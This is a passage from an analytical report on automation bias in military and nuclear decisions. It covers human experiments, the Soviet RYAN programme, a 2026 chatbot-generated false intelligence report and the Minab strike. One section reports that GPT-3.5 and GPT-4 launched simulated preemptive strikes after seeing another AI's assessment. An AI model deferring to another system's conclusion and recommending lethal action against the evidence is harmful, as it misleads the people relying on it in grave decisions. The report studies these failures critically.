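Trained professionals made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors, though this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. Some pilots remembered seeing cues that had not been there, much as members of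 the Vincennes crew remembered a climbing airliner as descending.

### Choosing a missile

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, applied this research to weapons control. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, she and Guerlain studied a planned version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that had just switched on its radar, the controller would have to choose which missile to send.

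A computer can quickly rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead. It is less suited to choosing the best of those that remain, because the controller may have information the computer lacks. For example, if an intelligence agency expects a second target to appear soon, it may be worth holding back the missile that best suits the first.

Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 engineering students on printed mock-ups of the controller's display. The students had about 90 minutes of training and had to pass a quiz, which six others failed. One version of the display showed only the data on each missile, and the other added icons marking the computer's suggestions. Cummings and Guerlain measured how quickly and accurately the students chose. The experimenters concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and could produce automation bias, so they kept it to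 a minimum for this decision. A paper exercise is weak evidence of how a trained controller would behave in combat, but this one revealed the problem early enough to change the design, which did not happen with Patriot or Aegis.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues later tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are rushed. Participants used it significantly more often under time pressure, but there was no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem. The tool's designers may have intended people to use it more when they have less time, so greater use is automation bias only if people stop checking answers that they could and should have checked.

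### Why a reliable machine can make people careless

In a 2016 review of this research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation's accuracy was constantly very high than when it varied. A likely reason is that checking takes effort and rarely turns up an error when the machine is almost always right. When a machine is sometimes plainly wrong, its errors regularly remind users to check.

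A more reliable machine can lead to fewer errors even if its operators are more biased towards trusting it. Suppose one machine makes ten mistakes in 1,000 labels and its operators miss 30 per cent of them, while another makes two and its operators miss 70 per cent. On average, three mistakes get past the first crew and 1.4 past the second. The second crew is, however, worse placed for the unfamiliar crisis that Scharre worries about.

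### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

The early studies used small groups, mostly of American students. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

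In each round, respondents gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored respondents on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

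The curve shows how much people relied on AI advice, not how often the advice misled them, because it counts changes from wrong to right answers the same as changes from right to wrong. The rates also include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, so people had no reason to change it. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of all rounds. If people changed their answers only in those rounds, they switched in about 40, 50 and 32 per cent of them.

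The right-hand end of the curve is also less certain than the rest, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly and about three-quarters scored below 0.32 on a background scale from 0 to 1. A separate result, for respondents who had done badly in practice, is better evidence that knowing more about AI helps. When these respondents changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, those with little AI background went from wrong to right about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most background.

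Some of the people who relied heavily on the AI may have been acting sensibly. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Suppose someone is right with probability *p* and thinks the adviser is right with probability *q*. When they disagree on a two-way choice, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the adviser is:

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

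A person who is right 53 per cent of the time and believes the AI adviser is right 80 per cent of the time should, when the two disagree, put the chance that the adviser is right at 78 per cent and change the answer. The advice was right only half the time, but respondents could not have known that from a description of the adviser as extensively tested. Whether they were biased therefore depends on whether one judges them by the adviser's actual reliability or by what the experimenters told them about it.

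### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues compare them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They report automation bias in 3.9 per cent of the cadets' trials and 9.0 per cent of the civilians', and algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. These figures cover only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

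The percentages are easy to misread because their denominators are unexpectedly broad. They must include every easy trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, because the reported counts are close to the expected number of such trials. Four of the nine possible conditions in each round involved AI advice, so one would expect about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 of these trials for the civilians and 524 for the cadets. The paper reports 1,592 and 516. The table estimates the rates on a more useful basis by assuming that exactly half the advice was wrong.

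| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Wrong advice followed | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Correct advice counted as "rejected" | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of trials with correct advice (estimate) | 90% | 89% |

Kahn and colleagues also separately analysed the trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, and the estimates are almost the same as the unadjusted ones. These are the better figures to quote for how often wrong advice misled people.

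Even these figures understate the influence of wrong advice on people who were right to begin with. Someone whose first answer is wrong already agrees with the wrong advice, so the experiment cannot count that trial as bias. Civilians got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right and cadets 77 per cent. If their first answers in the easy trials were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led civilians to abandon a correct answer about 35 per cent of the time and cadets about 10 per cent.

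A more serious problem is that the "aversion" figures almost certainly include people who answered correctly, received advice that agreed with them, and kept their answer. People can only reject advice they disagree with, so to reject 90 per cent of the correct advice, participants would have needed to answer wrongly at first in at least 90 per cent of the trials where the advice was correct. Their practice scores make that very unlikely.

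Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals are about twice what that selection would allow. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The problem is larger than they acknowledge, because many of the people they count as averse did not disagree with the AI. Their conclusion that aversion was much more common than bias relies on this count.

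The practice scores allow a rough correction. Of an estimated 796 civilian trials with correct advice, about 414 would have begun with a correct answer. The advice could have helped in the remaining 382, and people rejected it in about 304 of those, or 80 per cent. For the cadets, the same method gives 30 rejections in 59 trials, or 51 per cent. On these figures, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, whereas the paper finds no difference in aversion between the groups.

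The correction for cadets, however, is very uncertain. If chance had given them 20 more or 20 fewer trials with correct advice than expected, their rejection rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 84 per cent. The researchers could settle this by publishing how many first answers already matched the advice.

### Does military training explain the difference?

The experiment does not show that military training caused the cadets' lower rate of commission errors. The civilians took the test in 2022 and came from nine countries, while the cadets took it three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also mostly men, knew more about AI and were much better at identifying the aircraft. The statistical adjustments cover several of these differences but not nationality or the three-year gap. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course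 credit that did not depend on how well they did.

The cadets responded sensibly to information about their adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That description made almost no difference to the young civilians. This fits Kahn and colleagues' view that cadets learn to match their trust to a system's testing. But neither group responded significantly differently to an AI than to a human analyst. If wrong advice from a person has the same effect, the errors may come from deference to advisers in general, and removing the AI would not necessarily prevent them.

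In the 2026 analysis, a person's AI background did not predict how often wrong advice misled them. This seems to conflict with the earlier curve, but the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve that rises and then falls.

### A preemptive strike on the AI's advice

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people each worked through five invented nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

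Some participants had no AI. The others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though the experimenter had written it. The AI was reliable in all four early crises for one group, but for another it gave an unreasonably high estimate in one low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI's assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

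| Experience of the AI | Launched a preemptive strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI failed in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

This experiment comes closer than the others to the decision that worries people about AI in nuclear command and control. The participants with a reliable AI also raised their estimates of the danger, so they did not just obey a recommendation they disbelieved. But the groups were small: the percentages fit three of 34 people, 11 of 35 and four of 44. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the reliable AI therefore runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points. An effect near the bottom of that range would be well short of a threefold increase, though it would still be alarming if it applied to presidents.

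No group received the same assessment from a human adviser. People might have been just as willing to follow a general who had been right four times in a row, and the West Point results give some reason to expect that. The design also cannot separate the effect of the 67 per cent estimate from that of the explicit recommendation to strike. The estimate alone may have mattered a good deal, since participants tended to launch when they put the risk above about 61 per cent.

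It was also reasonable to give the AI some weight, because participants had only about four seconds for each indicator, and an assistant that had been right every time might have weighed the indicators better than they could. Acting on its conclusion when the evidence in front of them pointed the other way was a mistake, but most participants avoided it. Even in the group with a reliable AI, about 69 per cent declined to strike.

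One earlier failure seems to have removed the effect entirely, so exposing people to failures may be worth studying as a form of training. But the experiment tested these participants only on another false warning. They may have become better at judging the AI's advice or just started ignoring it. An experimenter could tell which by giving the same people a correct warning that contradicted their first impression and seeing whether they rejected that too.

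The thesis also tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same crises in place of people. Without the AI assessment, neither launched a strike in the fifth crisis. When shown assessments from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Both models are now old and ten runs is very few, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The result suggests that a second AI may be a poor check on the first if it can read the first one's conclusion.

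### Why the rates differ so much

The rate at which people followed wrong advice ranges from 8 to 65 per cent across these experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | When the advice arrived | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first study | Students with the aid | Before they had judged the event, during other work | 65% |
| Skitka, second study | Students alone or in pairs | Before they had judged the event, during other work | 54% |
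| Kahn and colleagues | Young civilians | After their first answer | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | After their first answer | 8% |
| Undergraduate thesis | People with a previously reliable AI | Alongside the evidence | 31%, against 9% who struck without an AI |

The timing of the advice probably explains much of this. Someone who has already answered has looked at the evidence and has a view to defend. In other laboratory experiments, people tended to underuse an aid when they saw its answer only after giving their own. Skitka's students could wait for the aid to signal an event, and many did. A missile-warning officer is closer to the students' position, because he usually sees the computer's label before forming a view of the track. The cadets' 8 per cent may therefore be too optimistic a guide to how officers would respond to a wrong label.

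Participants also differed in how easily they could check what the computer told them. In the aircraft survey, they could compare a picture with a guide and had nothing else to attend to during those few seconds. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges but also had to keep steering. Correct evidence on the screen did not help much if they were looking elsewhere, which was also the problem with the adviser on the Vincennes. A president has no track to inspect, so is more like a participant in the harder rounds of the aircraft survey, in which a decisive feature was hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their error count because nobody could have verified the advice.

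Participants' prior trust also came from different sources. In the aircraft survey, people had to rely on a one-sentence description of an adviser they had never used. Participants in the thesis saw four outcomes, and those in Skitka's first study worked with the aid for more than an hour. An officer may use the same warning system for years. If trust grows with a good record, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, real users could be more biased than any of these participants.

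The effect of real stakes is harder to predict. Participants in these experiments could not cause a war or lose their careers, and a person facing those risks might check much more carefully. Political leaders may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But fear and fatigue make it harder to weigh conflicting evidence, and a real crisis would involve far more than 25 indicators.

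### The people nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have measured automation bias in serving missile-warning officers or heads of state. In the nearest study of air defence, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues designed new displays for the officers who direct a warship's combat centre and worked with eight expert Navy tactical officers. Earlier tests had found that the existing systems served experienced officers poorly and that the officers periodically lost track of the situation. The study aimed to help officers make better decisions, not to measure how often wrong advice would mislead them.

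Surveys of military attitudes do not show whether people would follow an automated aid in practice. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets and found that they trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Skitka's students also had reservations about their aid, but they still followed it.

If a display hides a conflict between two readings, an experiment with students can reveal the problem as well as one with officers. Students are a poor guide to how often trained staff would make the same error, though, because experience can make it either less or more likely. Officers know what a false track looks like, but they also have procedures to follow and superiors to answer to, and they have seen many correct labels over the years.

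Experimenters have to make machines fail far more often than they do in service, and testing officers would not remove this limit. Skitka's aid got 12 of 100 events wrong, and the advice in the aircraft survey was wrong half the time. An experimenter needs about 175 independent trials with wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 8 and 18 per cent. If the system gave wrong advice only once in 1,000 labels, each group would have to judge about 175,000 labels. Experimenters avoid this by adding errors, but people who see frequent errors learn to check, so the measured rates of automation bias may be too low for a warning system that almost never fails.

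## Predicting an attack: from the Soviet RYAN programme to AI-written intelligence

Governments try to forecast whether an adversary is preparing to attack, and a forecast can change what leaders believe months before a satellite detects a launch. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union's RYAN programme used a computer to help make such forecasts, and many of the programme's problems came from the people who collected the evidence.

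### RYAN and the search for a surprise attack

In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence set up a joint programme, RYAN, to detect the preparations. The name came from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise invasion of 1941. They also feared the American Pershing II missiles due in West Germany at the end of 1983, which they believed could reach Moscow within minutes.

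Much of what outsiders know about the collection comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and copied his instructions. In February 1983 Moscow told the London office to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, follow the movements of senior officials, and monitor blood donation. It also wanted to know if the price paid to donors rose, although British donors were unpaid. By the end of 1984, according to East German secret police files, the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators.

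A list of 292 indicators produces warnings by chance. If each indicator has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons, and they are independent, the chance that at least one appears in that fortnight is 1 − 0.99²⁹² ≈ 95 per cent. Headquarters can allow for this only if it also hears about the indicators that did not appear.

Gordievsky said that his colleagues in London doubted an attack was coming, but Moscow required them to report alarming signs and nobody wanted to damage his career by objecting. The reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later described the work as a waste of time, though his service took part in it.

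Leaving out the negative findings can reverse what the evidence shows. Take an invented indicator that appears in 90 per cent of fortnights before an attack and 30 per cent of ordinary ones. Seeing it triples the odds of an attack, and not seeing it divides them by seven. An officer who watches ten such indicators in an ordinary fortnight will see about three. If he reports all ten results, the odds change by a factor of:

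3³ / 7⁷ ≈ 1 / 30,000

If he reports only the three he saw, the odds rise 27-fold. Everything in his report is true, but the report gives his superiors reason to worry about a fortnight that should have reassured them.

### A computer score for national strength

The KGB also had a computer model. The best public description of it is in a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House advisory panel, which the US government declassified in 2015. The model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. It fixed the strength of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

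Soviet score = 100 × weighted Soviet strength / weighted American strength

The KGB considered a score of 60 or more safe and 40 a critical threshold. In 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo received the results once a month. One source told American intelligence that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40, but nobody has corroborated this.

The score measured relative strength and contained no direct evidence of American intentions. If American strength grew by 10 per cent while Soviet strength stayed the same, the score would fall from 45 to 41, even if nobody in Washington had become more likely to order an attack. To treat a low score as a warning, Soviet leaders had to assume that an enemy with a large enough lead would strike. Someone who saw only the score could easily forget this assumption and the thousands of weights that other people had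 chosen for the calculation.

Officers in the field sent reports they doubted to RYAN because headquarters demanded them. They did not trust the computer too much, though RYAN is often cited as a case of excessive trust in one. Automation bias is more plausible among the leaders who received the computer's score, but the 1990 review could not establish how much the score influenced them.

Historians also disagree about how frightened those leaders were. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, and Gordievsky said that Moscow sent its offices an urgent message wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. A CIA-led estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. The advisory board later thought the United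 States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

The historian Simon Miles went further in 2020, arguing from Warsaw Pact archives that RYAN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer and that Soviet-bloc observers took the exercise calmly. His evidence weakens the claim that the programme itself nearly caused a war, as does the fact that the score of 45 dates from the year after the exercise, but RYAN could still have had a more general effect. The search for an attack was already under way when the Oko satellites raised their false alarm in September 1983, and an officer who had spent months reading RYAN reports might have believed it more readily than Petrov did.

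### A chatbot's finding in a standard report

RYAN took many officers and years of work. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes how one analyst with a chatbot produced a false warning that spring, during the American war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and it nearly led to an armed boarding.

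Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's story. The analyst, at Special Operations Command, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

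| Reader | What they had | What they lacked or may have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Intelligence on the manifest, and the chatbot's answer | Perhaps a clear view of which sources supported the answer |
| Commanders | A report in the usual format | Apparently, any sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Boarding teams and aircrews | Presumably orders that relied on the report | Presumably, the evidence behind it |
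| Officials who checked | The underlying intelligence, and the fact that AI had been used | CNN's account does not make this clear |

The format mattered because readers used it as a rough guide to quality. Before AI, an analyst who wrote a polished report had usually spent hours with the evidence. Suppose 95 per cent of careful analyses used the standard format, but only 20 per cent of careless ones did. Seeing the format would then have raised the odds that the work was careful almost fivefold. If AI can format anything in seconds, 95 per cent of careless analyses may also use the standard format, and readers could then no longer use it to judge how careful the work was. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, makes a similar point about the report's familiar appearance.

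The chatbot also merged its sources. An analyst who read a news item and an intercepted conversation separately might notice if both repeated the same rumour about the ship. But a commander who reads a single sentence about the cargo cannot tell whether two sources support it, or one, or none. Doubt is lost in a similar way when a missile warning passes from one officer to the next, though here some of it may have been lost before anyone began writing.

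Keating describes the incident as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst made a commission error by passing on the chatbot's wrong answer, but it is unclear whether this was bias, because neither the chatbot's usual accuracy nor the manifest is public. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is even less clear whether the commanders showed automation bias. If they did not know that AI had written the report, they were trusting a colleague and the report's format, and training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped.

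The whole account comes from four people CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text, in which two of the four describe the boarding preparations. One of those two and another person describe the aircraft. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN gave neither the real cargo nor the ship's destination. Many other outlets repeated CNN's story without independently confirming it.

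How close China and the United States came to war is a matter of opinion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted that a boarding would cause a serious diplomatic incident, which seems more likely than war. The two countries would have had to make several further decisions before anyone fired, let alone considered nuclear weapons.

It would also help to know why officials looked again. If the rules required someone to check the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if one person happened to be curious, the outcome was mostly luck. Either way, the officials had time that a president facing a missile warning would not have, because a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea and the people watching it can wait.

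The same mistake could easily recur. Ynet reports one source's claim that the ship was not an isolated case. Officials told CNN that no single standard governs how the military verifies AI-generated information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service in five months. Most of that work has nothing to do with intelligence, but even a low error rate matters at that scale. If analysts wrote 10,000 AI-assisted reports a month and one in 1,000 contained a serious false claim, there would be ten such reports a month, and one would still get through if readers caught the other nine.

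### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told reporters that overreliance on AI was one of many small failures that had led to the strike. The AI was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data to help staff prepare targets and direct operations.

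The false information predated the war. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes commercial satellite images from about 2017 that showed new walls between the school and the compound. Images from the next year showed bright paint and a football field. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system separate from the targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, people reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct its entry in the targeting database.

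The New York Times had reported that targeting staff used images about seven years old in which no school was visible. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show that the football field had been there for at least a year by 2019. The staff may have had older or poorer images than reported, or they may have overlooked what the images showed.

Maven's role is much less certain. Nobody has published evidence that it malfunctioned or that it selected the school by itself. It may have recommended the site, or it may only have included a target that people had already chosen from the database. Officials agree that it saved time. Staff in earlier wars could spend hours preparing a proposed list of targets, but before the Iran campaign they did much of this work in minutes with Maven's help, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school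 strike*.

The clearest sign of automation bias is in the human review. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence. When it flagged nothing, they may have taken this as a reason for confidence, which would be an omission error. The lack of an alert is evidence only if the software checks for the problem. If Maven would have produced no alert whether the building was a barracks or a school, the lack of one should not have changed anyone's estimate of which it was. Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government was responsible for the data.

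Other weaknesses had little to do with AI. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A list of 1,000 targets would still contain five errors if it were 99.5 per cent correct. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilians near a target, and none of their members reviewed the Minab site. A review would probably have caught the mistake, since the school operated openly and recent pictures of it were on sale.

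Agahi reasonably presents Minab as a warning about relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence, but the decisive error was a false entry in a database that people maintained. A slower process using the same entry could have hit the same building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. AI probably contributed by letting staff prepare so many targets so quickly, and by giving them a reason to think that something else had checked the targets.

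Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some. These functions might have flagged the school using recent images, but they could not have found the analyst's note unless someone had also connected the system that held it.

These findings remain provisional because the officials spoke anonymously and the Pentagon has not released its report. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had delayed ordering the usual intelligence review. By September, officials described the investigation as nearly complete. The Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation.

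### Bad intelligence without AI

History strongly supports Jacquelyn Schneider's reply that bad intelligence officers existed long before chatbots. RYAN is one example. Another is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an old address. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. Much of this happened again at Minab 27 years later, including the failure to heed an analyst.

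Even if this reply is right, AI could still make things worse. A careless analyst used to be limited by how fast he could write. He also had to choose his own sources, so a colleague could ask him why he believed one of them. An analyst who has asked a chatbot may not be able to answer. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to it may trust it too readily.

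AI could also prevent some errors of the older kind. A program that compared every entry in a target database with this year's satellite images would have had a good chance of finding the school, and no staff could do this by hand for thousands of sites. To learn whether AI prevents more errors than it causes, the military would have to compare the error rates of reports written with and without it on similar subjects. It does not appear to have published such a comparison. The cases of the ship and the school cannot settle the question, because journalists hear about failures far more often than about routine reports that were right.

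### Acting before a launch

American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for action against an enemy's missiles before they are launched, the period to the left of the launch on a timeline. Such action includes cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the Army and Navy. The magazine argues that AI for predicting launches and finding launchers will move the danger of escalation to an earlier stage, when no missile is in the air and a pledge to keep a human in control of nuclear launch may not apply.

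One of its examples is Rhombus Power, an AI company with a $200 million Air Force contract. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. The magazine doubts that this is good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. But the figure means very little without knowing what the software predicted, since a program that predicted no nuclear attack every day would have been right every time so far.

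For rare events the false-alarm rate matters more. Suppose the chance that an adversary will launch a nuclear attack in a given month is 1 in 10,000, and software predicts 78 per cent of such attacks but also gives a false prediction in 1 per cent of quiet months. When it predicts an attack, the chance that one is coming is:

(0.0001 × 0.78) / (0.0001 × 0.78 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.8 per cent

A government that struck first on that prediction would be attacking a country with no plan to launch more than 99 times in 100.

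It might also never find out, because no one can tell from a destroyed launcher whether its crew would have fired. Officials could count the strike as an attack prevented and trust the software more next time.

Intentions are harder to detect than equipment. Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, argues that stability may depend on warnings not arriving faster than people can understand them, and discusses China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Software could count the ships and aircraft in such an exercise within seconds, but the count would not show whether they were there to rehearse an attack or to begin one.

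Adversaries may react to the search for their missiles. If a state has 20 mobile missiles and American software can find each one 90 per cent of the time, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the detection rate rises to 99 per cent, the chance of finding them all rises to about 82 per cent. These figures assume that the finds are independent, but they show why improving an already high detection rate could frighten an adversary most. A government that thinks it may lose its whole force has a strong reason to disperse its missiles in a crisis or give local commanders permission to fire, and prediction software might classify either step as preparation for an attack.

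Earlier intelligence can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their software identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it is plausible that a leader who learns early that movements are routine would be less likely to believe a later warning. The New Republic relies mainly on contracts, official statements and planning documents, and does not show that an AI prediction has led anyone to attack a nuclear force. Its argument is persuasive about where new errors could arise, but much less so about how likely they are.

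## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France and China have all promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of their promises concern the decision to use a weapon or the steps that carry it out. They contain little about the software that detects a launch, labels the track or generates advice for the people who brief a president.

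Suppose software labels a harmless track as an attack, duty officers pass the label on, and a president believes it and orders a launch. A person made the decision and people carried it out, so the launch probably didn't break a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

### The broad wording of 2022

The Biden administration promised in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human "in the loop" for every critical action in "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers what happens after the president gives an order, and "informing" appears to cover much of what happens before it, including any warning of an attack.

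Chris McGuire, then at the White House, had suggested a statement on AI and nuclear decisions in mid-2021. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, he recalls that Pentagon staff found the idea weird and that it "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". This may help explain why the sentence does not specify which actions count as critical.

The promise would be impossible to keep literally. A satellite's processor discards faint readings before anyone sees them, which helps determine what a president hears, and no officer could approve each discard. The administration presumably meant something looser, such as having a person review each assessment before it goes to the president. But an officer could meet that standard and still pass on a false label after a few seconds' thought.

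France, Britain and the United States also submitted a joint working paper to the UN in 2022. Shanahan notes that they promised "human control and involvement" in the same range of actions and did not mention AI. "Control" may be a stricter standard than "in the loop", because an officer who cannot check a label is involved in the warning but has little control over it.

### The narrower statement by Biden and Xi

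On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked towards such a statement for a couple of years. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms-control official on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the Lima statement was much simpler and less expansive than the American pledge. He described it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and would not call it an agreement.

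The Lima wording leaves out "informing". If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, a human has still controlled the decision in the ordinary sense. Under a stricter reading, a person misled by a machine is not in control, but then a false report from a spy or a general would also break the promise. Neither government has suggested that it meant the stricter reading.

India took a similar position at the UN in October 2026. Its delegate, Manish Tewari, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but the principle he stated covers only the final decision.

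### American law, and policy in late 2026

Congress wrote a related principle into the annual defence act for 2025. According to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, the section makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, specifically the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

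All three concern the weapons or the orders sent down to them. Validating a message from command authorities means checking that an order to fire is genuine, whereas the faulty chip of June 1980 corrupted messages on their way up. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) presented the section as the policy Biden and Xi had agreed on, but it differs slightly from what they said about who makes the decision, because Congress was concerned with people acting to carry it out.

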